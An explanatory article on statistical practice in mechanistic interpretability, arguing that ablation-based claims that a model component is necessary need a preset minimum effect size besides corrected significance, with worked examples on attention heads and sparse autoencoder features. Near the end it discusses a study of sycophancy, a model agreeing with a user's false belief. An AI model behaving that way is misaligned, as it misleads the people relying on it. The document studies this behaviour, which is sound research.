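# Minimum effect sizes and corrected significance in claims that a model component is necessary

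## What is a necessity claim, and what do a p-value and an effect size each say about it?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts do. Many of their findings take the form "this part is necessary for that behaviour". To test such a claim, they disable the part, run the model again on a set of prompts and measure how much its performance drops. They often report a p-value with the result, and careful researchers correct it for the number of parts they tested. A small p-value is good reason to think that the drop is not zero, but not that it is large, which is how most readers will understand "necessary". One remedy is to require, besides a significant corrected p-value, a minimum drop that the researchers fixed before they saw the data.

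### Heads, features and the margin between two answers

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe this record, the residual stream, as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. It gives each earlier token a weight, uses those weights to combine what the stream holds at those positions, and adds the result at the current position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have long used for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

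A component can be a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for a given input) rather than a unit that the network's designers put there. One example is a sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large stock, and each unit corresponds to one such direction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that these features spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so removing one means taking a pattern out of many neurons at once. Researchers usually give features names, such as "negation". An ablation can test whether the direction matters to a behaviour, but not whether the name fits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that rebuilding the activations well does not establish that the directions match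 a unique set of concepts.

The behaviour also has to be measured. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model computes a logit for every possible next token, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the intact model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference, so a difference of 3 makes the right name about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret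 activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives, mainly because components' contributions roughly add up in logits, whereas the effect of one extra logit on a probability depends on the starting probability.

### What ablation puts in the component's place

Ablation sounds like deletion, but a transformer has no off switch for a component. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it, there is no null value, and the researcher has to write something in. Three choices are common, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines each of them exactly:

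- Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0 at every position.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts (20,000 samples in that paper, with a separate average for each token position).
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component had on another input, drawn at random.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part, which is its average over the reference prompts, and a part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average as a fixed offset, and they used mean ablation instead. They took the average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the task's own sentences would have kept whatever is constant in the task,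 including the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information the model needs.

The choice of ablation method can change the measured damage. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation, contrary to what the split above would suggest. *Through the Looking Glass*, however, removed the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction and got results within seven percentage points of each other under all three replacements. An effect size therefore means little unless the ablation method is reported with it, and the web guide *Criterion I1 — Necessity* accepts a component as necessary only if the behaviour degrades under at least two methods.

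Coding errors can also distort measured effect sizes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to program single-head zero ablation that doesn't isolate any head, because it acts after the layer has mixed its heads' outputs. Across heads, the effects from this version had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the corrected version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

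The effect itself is simple arithmetic. For prompt i, run the model intact and record the logit difference; run it again with the head ablated and record it again; then subtract:

d(i) = logit difference of the intact model − logit difference of the ablated model

If the margin falls from 3.4 to 3.1 logits on some prompt, d(i) is 0.3. A positive value means that the head was helping. (Wang and colleagues also found heads that work against the right answer, and for these the sign turns round.) The average over n prompts,

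D = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)] / n,

is the effect size in logits. Other units are possible, among them standardised effect sizes, which divide D by its spread across prompts. The average belongs to the prompts that went into it: Joshi and colleagues hold that an ablation supports claims about how an edit changes a metric over a set of prompts, and that stronger claims need stronger evidence.

### Necessary, sufficient, and necessary enough to matter

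A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda match each idea to an experiment on a pair of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. To test necessity, the researcher copies a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and looks for what breaks. The test for sufficiency copies the activation in the opposite direction and looks for what recovers.

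A component can be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour without being both. Suppose a behaviour needs two heads together, like an AND gate. Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but repairing only one in a corrupted run doesn't restore it, so neither is sufficient. If either head can produce the behaviour alone, like an OR gate, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a real model. They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, but knocking out all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A component can therefore contribute to a behaviour in the intact model and still fail a test of necessity.

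"Necessary" is also ambiguous about the size of the effect. Nearly everyone who reads that a head is necessary for picking the right name expects the model to fail, or to do clearly worse, without it. Read strictly, though, the word covers any change at all. If removing the head lowers the model's margin from 3.00 to 2.99 logits, then the head was necessary for a margin of 3.00.

Published criteria often sit close to the strict reading. Li and Subramani study circuits, sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and give necessity a formula:

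necessity = (accuracy with a random control set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

They interpret a positive value as evidence that the components are causally important. The formula sets no minimum above zero, although the paper reports the values and calls some of them low. Wang and colleagues did state a minimum. They removed each head in their circuit, usually with related heads already knocked out, and described every head's impact as nontrivial, meaning at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.036 logits. They say that some heads contribute little. None of this is an error, but a reader cannot tell from the word "necessary" alone whether the loss was 1% or 80%. From here on, a necessity claim is a claim that the behaviour fails or weakens materially when the component is removed.

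### One model, 144 heads

In an invented example, a research team ablates a model's 144 attention heads one at a time on the same n prompts. The clean margin, the intact model's average logit difference, is 3 logits. For every head, the effect d(i) varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits.

The uncertainty in D comes from the choice of prompts, since a forward pass of the model can be exactly repeatable. Another draw of n prompts would probably give a slightly different D. The standard error measures how much D would vary between such draws, and is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and 100 prompts, it is 0.5/10 = 0.05 logits. Suppose that ablating one head on those 100 prompts produces an average drop of 0.2 logits.

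The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test checks, here that the head's true average effect over all prompts of this kind is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The drop of 0.2 is four standard errors from zero, so its p-value is about 0.00012. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at or below a cut-off α, usually 0.05, which they are supposed to choose in advance.

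Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 common misreadings of these numbers, two of which matter here. The p-value of 0.00012 is calculated by assuming that the head has no effect, so it is not the probability that this assumption is true. Significance also doesn't show that an effect is important, since very minor effects can be significant in a large study. To judge the size of an effect, they refer readers to the confidence interval. A 95% interval contains the effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, and if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. For this head, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.3 logits, or 3% to 10% of the clean margin, a range that the p-value alone does not give.

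### Correcting for the other 143 tests

The team ran 144 tests. If no head had any effect, about seven of those tests would still be significant on average at a cut-off of 0.05. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests of true null hypotheses as 1 − (1 − α)^k, where α is the cut-off. With α at 0.05, that chance is 40% for ten tests and above 99.9% for 144.

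So the researchers have to adjust for the whole family of tests, meaning every test that could have produced the claim. If they would have reported whichever of the 144 heads came out significant, the family has 144 tests, even if the paper mentions only one head. *Refit the Probe* (2026), an interpretability paper, explicitly defines its family as eight primary ablation tests, from two tasks, two models and two types of control.

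Three procedures are used most often. In the table, m is the number of tests in the family, and p(1) to p(m) are the p-values ordered from smallest to largest.

| Procedure | Which results count as significant | Error rate it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | every p-value at or below α/m | family-wise error rate |
| Holm | compare p(1) with α/m, p(2) with α/(m − 1), and in general p(i) with α/(m − i + 1); stop at the first that is too large and keep those before it | family-wise error rate |
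| Benjamini-Hochberg | find the largest i for which p(i) ≤ iα/m; keep p(1) to p(i) | false discovery rate |

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counted as zero when there are none. Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate* that Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate however the p-values depend on one another, and that Holm never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, can reject more, but its guarantee assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent. The p-values for attention heads that are tested on the same prompts and feed into one another may not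 meet this assumption.

Suppose the five smallest of the 144 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.00035, 0.0012 and 0.0016, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/144, or 0.000347, so two heads pass. Holm compares the third p-value with 0.05/142, or 0.000352, so three heads pass. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the fifth with 5 × 0.05/144, or 0.0017, so all five pass. The difference can be large in practice. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* applied both Benjamini-Hochberg and Bonferroni to 141 hypotheses about model internals; 84 survived Benjamini-Hochberg and 67 survived Bonferroni.

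Which error rate to control depends on what the paper will claim. The false discovery rate suits a team that wants a shortlist of heads for further study and can tolerate a few false positives. Holm is the better default for a claim that one particular head is necessary, because that head could be a false positive even if the average share of false positives across the list is low. *Refit the Probe* used Holm.

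With too few random ablations, no result can stay significant after correction for many tests. That paper compared each ablation with 500 ablations of random directions, a form of matched control, and computed p as (number of random ablations at least as damaging + 1)/(500 + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. That is small enough for eight tests, since 8 × 0.002 is 0.016. With 144 tests, even a head whose ablation did more damage than every random one would have a corrected p-value near 0.29. The team in the example would need almost 2,900 random ablations for any head to pass the first step of the Holm correction.

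### The two-part rule

The head with the drop of 0.2 logits is still significant after correction, since 144 × 0.00012 is about 0.02. The correction affects only the significance test, so the effect size is still 0.2 logits. Whether losing 7% of the margin makes a head necessary depends on how the researchers define "necessary", and they have to choose a minimum effect size to settle it.

A necessity claim meets the two-part rule only if the corrected test against zero is significant and the estimated drop in performance reaches a minimum effect size fixed before the data were seen. The corrected test assesses whether the drop could easily be an accident of which prompts the team drew and how many heads it tried. The minimum is for judging whether the estimated drop is big enough to justify the claim.

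Suppose the team had set a minimum drop of 0.3 logits, a tenth of the clean margin. The head with the drop of 0.2 logits would fail to meet it, despite its tiny p-value. A head with an average drop of 0.35 logits on ten prompts would meet the minimum but fail the significance test, because its 95% interval includes zero even before any correction. A head with a drop of 0.4 logits on 100 prompts would pass both.

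Greenland and colleagues do not propose this rule, but their warning about significance and importance is the reason for it. They also mention that a test can take "no greater than a particular amount" as its hypothesis instead of zero, which is the idea behind minimum-effect tests. These tests combine the two requirements more strictly than the two-part rule, which requires only the estimate to reach the minimum. An estimate of 0.31 logits with a standard error of 0.05 reaches a minimum of 0.3 but is quite compatible with a true effect below it.

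## Why can an effect survive correction and still be too small to matter?

Three quantities determine the p-value of an ablation effect: the average drop D, the standard deviation s of the drops across prompts, and the number of prompts n. With a large sample, the test against zero uses

z = D / (s/√n) = D × √n / s,

which is the average drop divided by its standard error. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the same statistic for the one-sample t-test, whose p-values are almost identical once there are thousands of prompts. The model and the ablation method determine the true values of D and s, but the researchers choose n. If the true average drop is even slightly above zero, D and s settle down as the team adds prompts while √n keeps growing, so z eventually exceeds any cut-off. Quadrupling the number of prompts doubles z. (This holds for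 independent prompts; near-copies of the same prompt add less information than the formula assumes.)

The z-score also has no units. Dividing every drop d(i) by 1,000 also divides D and s by 1,000, so z and the p-value stay the same. A reader who has only the p-value therefore cannot tell a loss of 1 logit from a loss of 0.001 logits.

An average effect of exactly zero is unlikely in a neural network. Ablating a head changes the residual stream, which usually moves the logits a little, and the increases and decreases need not cancel out over all prompts. With enough prompts, a test against zero will detect almost every head that helps at all.

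### A head worth 0.02 logits

In the 144-head example, the clean margin is 3 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Suppose ablating one of the heads lowers the margin by 0.02 logits on average, or 0.7%. The intact model gives the right name about 20.1 times the probability of the wrong one, and without the head the ratio is about 19.7. Few people would say the model needs this head to pick the right name.

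A necessity claim concerns drops only, so the team uses a one-sided test, which counts only drops as evidence against the null hypothesis. If the average drop stays at 0.02 logits as the team adds prompts, the results are:

| Prompts | Standard error (logits) | z | One-sided p | p after Bonferroni correction for 144 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.023 | 1 |
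| 10,000 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |
| 40,000 | 0.0025 | 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Every row describes the same head. With 10,000 prompts, its z is 4, the same as for a head with a drop of 0.2 logits on 100 prompts.

Correction raises the cut-off for z. A single one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a z of about 1.64, and Bonferroni correction for 144 tests raises this to about 3.39. For the head with the drop of 0.02 logits, the team would need about 7,200 prompts instead of 1,700. Even a million tests would raise the cut-off only to about 5.33, which this head would reach with fewer than 18,000 prompts. The null hypothesis is still that the head's true average drop is zero. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg also change only how small a p-value has to be. None of these procedures sets a minimum effect in logits, so none can rule out an effect for being too small.

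By the same arithmetic, the smallest average drop that would be significant after Bonferroni correction is 3.39 × 0.5/√n, where n is the number of prompts. That is about 0.17 logits with 100 prompts, 0.017 with 10,000 and 0.0017 with a million. If researchers rely on the corrected test alone, the smallest effect they accept therefore depends on how many prompts they ran. Two teams studying the same head could reach opposite conclusions because one had the computing time to run more prompts.

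Precise measurement, like a large sample, can make a tiny effect significant, according to the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). In an ablation study, precision depends largely on s, the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. The intact and ablated runs use the same prompts, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the variation in prompt difficulty. If removing a head causes a loss of close to 0.02 logits on every prompt, s might be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the effect would then reach a z of 4 with only 100 prompts.

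More data help show how large the effect is by narrowing the confidence interval. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% interval for this head runs from about 0.010 to 0.030 logits, or 0.3% to 1% of the clean margin. These data make the head's effect statistically significant, but they also make a large average effect on such prompts implausible.

Patra and Jha (2026) work through a similar case outside machine learning in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice. A school district considering a reading app decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. In one version of the trial, with 100 pupils in each group, app users score 0.30 standard deviations higher. In another, with 10,000 in each group, they score 0.03 higher. Both trials give a p-value of 0.034. The 95% interval in the small trial runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the gain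 could be trivial or large. In the large trial it runs from 0.002 to 0.058, entirely below the district's 0.2 minimum.

### 178 significant layers out of 208

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a very large set of corrected ablation tests and published the effect sizes. They studied sparse autoencoder features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". These features are convenient to test because researchers know which output to check. If a feature represents "Manhattan", removing it should lower the model's logit for "Manhattan".

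The features came from the GemmaScope, LlamaScope and BatchTopK families of sparse autoencoders, which were each trained differently. The GemmaScope family also includes an older set for GPT-2 small. For the ablation tests, the researchers selected features whose directions pointed unusually clearly towards one token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token on input. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, ran the rest of the model, and averaged the change in the token's logit over those positions. They use a negative change to indicate damage.

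Each single-token feature was matched with controls, which were randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder that had a similar activation strength but were not single-token features. For each layer, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test compared the two groups. The test ranks all the changes and checks whether those for the single-token features tend to be lower than those for the controls. Because it uses only the ranks, its result, like z, does not depend on the units. Shrinking every change by a factor of 1,000 would not change the p-value.

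Seven combinations of model and autoencoder covered all or nearly all of the model's layers, for a total of 208 layer tests. Of these, 178 were significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 208. Cho and colleagues take this as confirming that the features are necessary under zero ablation, at least for the outputs they measured. The table lists the counts beside the median changes.

| Model and autoencoder family | Significant layers | Median change, single-token features (logits) | Median change, controls (logits) |
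|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

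In six of the seven rows, the median drop in the token's logit is less than 0.03. The effect is significant in every layer of Gemma-2-9B, yet the median change there is −0.0055 logits, which lowers the token's odds by about half a percent if the other logits don't change. The features have a much larger effect than their controls, about 40 times as large in the first row. But the controls have almost no effect, so even a tiny effect can exceed theirs.

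The counts are also a poor guide to which effects are larger. BatchTopK features on Gemma-3-1B have a median change about five times that of the features on Gemma-2-9B, but are significant in a smaller share of layers.

An effect too small to matter can survive correction partly because the sample is large. The sample in each test is the features found in that layer, not a set of prompts, and it ranges from one feature to more than 300. In layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, 280 features have an average change of −0.006 logits and a corrected p-value of 0.000008. In layer 30, 13 features have an average change 18 times as large, −0.108 logits, but a higher corrected p-value of 0.0002. Ranking the two layers by p-value would therefore put layer 0 first, despite its smaller effect.

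A significant result for a layer is also weak evidence about any particular feature in it. The test supports the claim that single-token features in this layer usually do more damage than comparable features, but some of them may do no damage at all.

### How large the effects were

The average effects depend heavily on depth. For BatchTopK features on Gemma-2-2B, the average change is −0.006 logits in the earliest quarter of the layers and −0.182 in the last quarter. The effect is significant in 24 of the 25 layers, so the number of significant layers doesn't reflect this thirtyfold difference.

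Cho and colleagues also report how many features change their token's logit by more than 0.1, roughly a 10% change in the token's odds. They label these features "damaged" but do not require a feature to be damaged to count as necessary. The figures below come from 26,594 features across six models, and the five categories cover 69% of those features.

| Word category | Number of features | Average change (logits) | Share changing the logit by more than 0.1 |
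|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

Only about 15% of the features in these categories combined exceed 0.1 logits. Content nouns make up more than half of all the features analyzed, and 87% of them do not reach that threshold.

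A minimum effect size of 0.1 logits would reduce the layer count much more for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models' results look almost equally strong when judged by the number of significant layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the average change reaches 0.1 logits in 26 of the 42 significant layers and falls short in the other 16, layers 2 to 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reaches 0.1 logits in 30 of the 31 significant layers. This minimum is only an illustration, because nobody had set it before the results were in.

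The Llama-3.1-8B features have large effects in logits, with average changes between −0.28 and −1.83 in layers 1 to 29. Yet for 97.7% of the features, the token stays within twice its former rank, so that a token in 10th place falls no lower than 20th. These results are compatible because the logit change comes from the model's actual output, while the researchers measured rank at the layer where they made the ablation. They did this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer. Whether a feature counts as necessary therefore depends on the definition, which the p-values cannot settle. About 70% of these features qualify if "necessary" means that the token loses at least 0.1 logits at the output, but very few do if it means that the token loses its place at the layer of the ablation.

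The paper also reports another effect size, the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when neither group tends to do more damage and 1 when the single-token feature does more damage in every comparison. It was between 0.56 and 0.70 on Gemma-2-2B against controls of similar activation strength. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.43 among the quarter of features with the weakest activations, and rose to between 0.69 and 0.83 among the strongest quarter. Unlike a p-value, this measure does not grow automatically with sample size, so including it is better than reporting significance alone. But it measures how consistently one group does more damage than the other, so it can be high even when the damage is minute.

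In one of the paper's robustness checks, the effect was highly significant but its median was small. The selection method favoured features that point towards their token, and any feature pointing that way might have the same effect, so Cho and colleagues compared 590 single-token features with 315 controls that pointed towards the token about equally strongly. The p-value was 6 × 10⁻²⁰ and the rank-biserial correlation was 0.37, which means that the single-token feature did more damage in roughly two out of three pairings. The median change was −0.0032 logits. The check is good evidence that the effect does not come merely from how the features were selected, but an effect of that size would not support a claim that the typical feature is necessary.

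Cho and colleagues report all these magnitudes and don't rest their conclusions on the count alone, but "178 of 208 layers" can mislead when it is repeated without the magnitudes. They describe the LlamaScope features as locally redundant, meaning that other features can make up for the loss, and they attribute the weak result for GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B to smaller effects. They also found that ablation in early layers barely changes the output but disrupts the following layers the most, with 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as ablation in late layers. Some individual features also have large effects on the output. Removing one BatchTopK feature for the token "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered that token's logit by 2.72.

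Krishnamachari's advice on reporting would prevent much of this. He recommends giving the absolute effect first, then the relative effect, the confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the test result. A summary of the Gemma-2-9B result in that order would start with a median loss of 0.0055 logits and end with the finding that all 42 layers were significant.

### The case for significance alone

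A defender of significance alone can reply that a tiny effect is still an effect. In an ablation experiment, researchers change one component and leave the prompt and the rest of the network's weights alone, so the ablation caused any drop that reliably differs from zero. If a theory holds that a head has no influence on the choice of name, a drop of 0.02 logits refutes it as surely as a drop of 2 would. Patra and Jha distinguish claims that an effect exists from claims about its size, and a p-value can support the first kind.

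Small effects can also add up. If each of the 144 heads contributed 0.02 logits and the contributions summed, the heads together would account for 2.88 of the 3 logits in the clean margin. A head with a small average effect can also have a large effect on a few prompts. For example, a head that contributes 2 logits on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest averages 0.02. In either case, discarding every head below the minimum would be a mistake.

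Small effects can be worth reporting and sometimes following up, but they don't support the claim that a single head is necessary for the behaviour. If many heads matter together, the necessity claim is about the set, and researchers should test it by ablating the set. If a head matters on one kind of prompt, the claim should name that kind, and a new sample of such prompts should show a large drop. If removing a head lowers the model's average margin by 0.02 logits on 10,000 prompts and the result survives correction, the test supports the causal claim that removing the head lowers the average margin on prompts of this kind. That claim may well be true, but the model still prefers the right name by 2.98 logits without the head.

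## What else goes wrong when only p-values are reported?

A minimum effect size is most useful for ruling out trivially small effects. Researchers who rely on p-values can also compare counts of significant results when those counts are not comparable, treat near-copies of a prompt as separate evidence, test a behaviour that has no room to change, overlook large differences between prompts, or find significant structure in a network that has learned nothing. The minimum helps with only some of these problems.

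### Comparing counts of significant results

Suppose ablating any one of 20 of a model's 144 heads lowers the margin by an average of 0.1 logits, with the usual standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, and ablating any of the other 124 has no effect. With 100 prompts, each of the 20 heads has about an 8% chance of reaching the Bonferroni cut-off of z = 3.39, so the team can expect about two significant heads. With 400 prompts, the chance rises to 73% and the expected count to about 15. A second model with the same average drops but half the standard deviation would also give about 15 significant heads with only 100 prompts.

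In this example, one model has two significant heads and the other has 15 only because one experiment was more precise. The average effects are identical, but a reader who sees only the counts will probably conclude that the second model spreads the behaviour over more heads. The two significant heads in the first model will also look stronger than they are, because a head needs an estimated drop of at least 0.17 logits to pass. Sample sizes also differed widely in the layer tests by Cho and colleagues, so their counts of significant layers are similarly hard to compare between models.

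A minimum drop of 0.3 logits would fix this example, because almost none of the 20 heads would reach it in any of the three experiments. It would not make counts comparable in general, because some heads will have true effects near the minimum, and a noisier experiment will put more of them on the wrong side of it.

The mistake can also occur with only two results. Suppose a team ablates one head in each of two models and tests each model on a separate sample of 100 prompts.

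| | Average drop (logits) | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head in model A | 0.19 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.01 after correction for 144 tests |
| Head in model B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.19 after correction for 144 tests |
| Difference between them | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.57, two-sided and uncorrected |

The first head is significant and the second is not, but the data give almost no reason to think that their effects differ. The difference needs its own test, and for two independent samples the statistic is

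z = (D₁ − D₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two average drops. For two heads tested on the same prompts, the team should subtract one drop from the other prompt by prompt and test the average of those differences. Contrasting verdicts are common even when nothing differs. If two heads have the same true effect and each has an even chance of reaching significance, exactly one of them will be significant in half of all such experiments. A minimum effect size doesn't prevent this error either, because drops of 0.31 and 0.29 logits fall on opposite sides of a minimum of 0.3.

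*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models handle ambiguous words, reports results that could be read this way. It describes ablations of selected attention heads in two models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. In the smaller model, the damage was significant for every type of ablation and on both outcome measures. In the larger one it was small. Zero ablation had a p-value of 0.001 on one measure and 0.05 on the other when averaged across layers, and there was no systematic effect on the best-performing layer. The heads may well matter less in the larger model, perhaps because other heads do the same work, as the paper suggests. But neither model's p-values test the difference between the two models.

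A comparison with random heads can go wrong in the same way. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) includes ablations in Geneformer, a transformer for single-cell gene activity data. Removing up to 50 of the heads that ranked highest for gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance, whereas removing random heads caused significant drops. It would be surprising if random heads mattered more than the highest-ranked ones, and showing that they do would require a test of the difference between the two ablations' effects. The paper also reports that most of its standardised effect sizes are indistinguishable from zero, so this difference may be small.

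### Twenty versions of the same sentence

Researchers often make prompts by putting different names and objects into a few sentence templates. If ablating a head does unusual damage on one prompt, it will probably do so on others from the same template. The usual standard error, s/√n, assumes that the prompts are independent, so it is too small for templated prompts.

How much too small depends on ρ, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in the drops d(i) that lies between templates rather than within them. With m templates and k variants of each, the variance of the average drop is

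ρs²/m + (1 − ρ)s²/(mk) = [s²/(mk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The first factor on the right is the variance that the usual formula gives for mk independent prompts. The second, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent prompts would be equally informative.

With 100 templates, 20 variants of each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 299 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.6 times what the usual formula gives. For a head with an average drop of 0.05 logits, z falls from 4.5 to 1.7, and the p-value after correction for 144 tests rises from 0.0006 to 1.

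Generating more variants of each template hardly helps. With 100 templates and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 100/0.3, or about 333, however many variants the team adds. Writing another 100 templates would double that limit.

A minimum effect size does not catch this problem, because the estimated drop is the same whether or not the prompts are treated as independent. Suppose a team uses 10 templates with 20 variants each, ρ is 0.6, and the average drop is 0.35 logits. If the team treats the 200 prompts as independent, it gets a z of 9.9 and a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.42 logits, so the head meets the two-part rule with a minimum of 0.3. But the design effect is 12.4, which leaves about 16 effective prompts. The correct z is 2.8, too low to survive correction, and the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.59. A simple fix is to average the drops within each template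 and run the test on the 10 averages.

Nobody can estimate ρ from a single template. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied sycophancy, here meaning a model's agreement with a user's false belief. The sycophancy prompts used different trivia questions, but in all of them the user used the same words to state an answer and ask whether it was correct. Testing many questions shows how much the effect varies from question to question, but not how much it would change with different wording.

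Models can also be near-copies of one another. Pandey's twelve models come from five laboratories, and the paper acknowledges that models from the same laboratory are not independent. The three Gemma-2 models, for example, share training data. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads in 17 models with human brain data. It also warns that the models are not independent samples of model families, and it presents its correlations across models as descriptive. A p-value that treated the 17 models as independent would be too small, for the same reason as one that ignores templates.

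### Behaviours with no room to change

A large p-value can mean that the measure could not detect the damage. Suppose ablating a head halves the logit difference, from 3 to 1.5, on every prompt. The correct name still has the higher logit each time, so accuracy is 100% with or without the head. If the team measures accuracy, every d(i) is zero and the p-value is 1.

Pandey's corrected results include several cells that the paper explains in this way. For each model, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they behaved when the user was right and when the user was wrong, ranked them again using plain true and false statements, and took the heads near the top of both lists. In six models, Pandey then tested these shared heads with three interventions: mean ablation, activation patching, and projection ablation, which removes a "sycophancy" direction from the residual stream. That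 gave a grid of 18 tests. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the grid, 14 had a q-value (a p-value adjusted by that procedure) below 0.05. The other four were:

| Model and intervention | Sycophancy rate before | Change (percentage points) | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mean ablation | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, projection ablation | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mean ablation | 39% | +3.5 | 0.87 |
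| Llama-3.3-70B, mean ablation | 3.5% | +3 | 0.42 |

The paper attributes both Qwen3-8B results to a ceiling and wrongly says that the rate had no room to decrease. A rate of 100% can fall, and setting the same heads' outputs to zero lowered it by 61 points. The milder interventions may still have weakened the model's preference for agreeing without reversing its answer on any prompt. Activation patching, which Pandey scored in logits, produced a significant shift of −0.31 in this model. The two q-values of 1 are therefore not evidence that the heads are irrelevant to sycophancy in Qwen3-8B.

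The paper attributes the Llama-3.3-70B result to the low starting rate of 3.5%. That rate could fall by at most 3.5 points, but it had plenty of room to rise, and projection ablation raised it by 27 points. The low baseline might hide a reduction in sycophancy, but it doesn't explain why mean ablation didn't cause a large increase.

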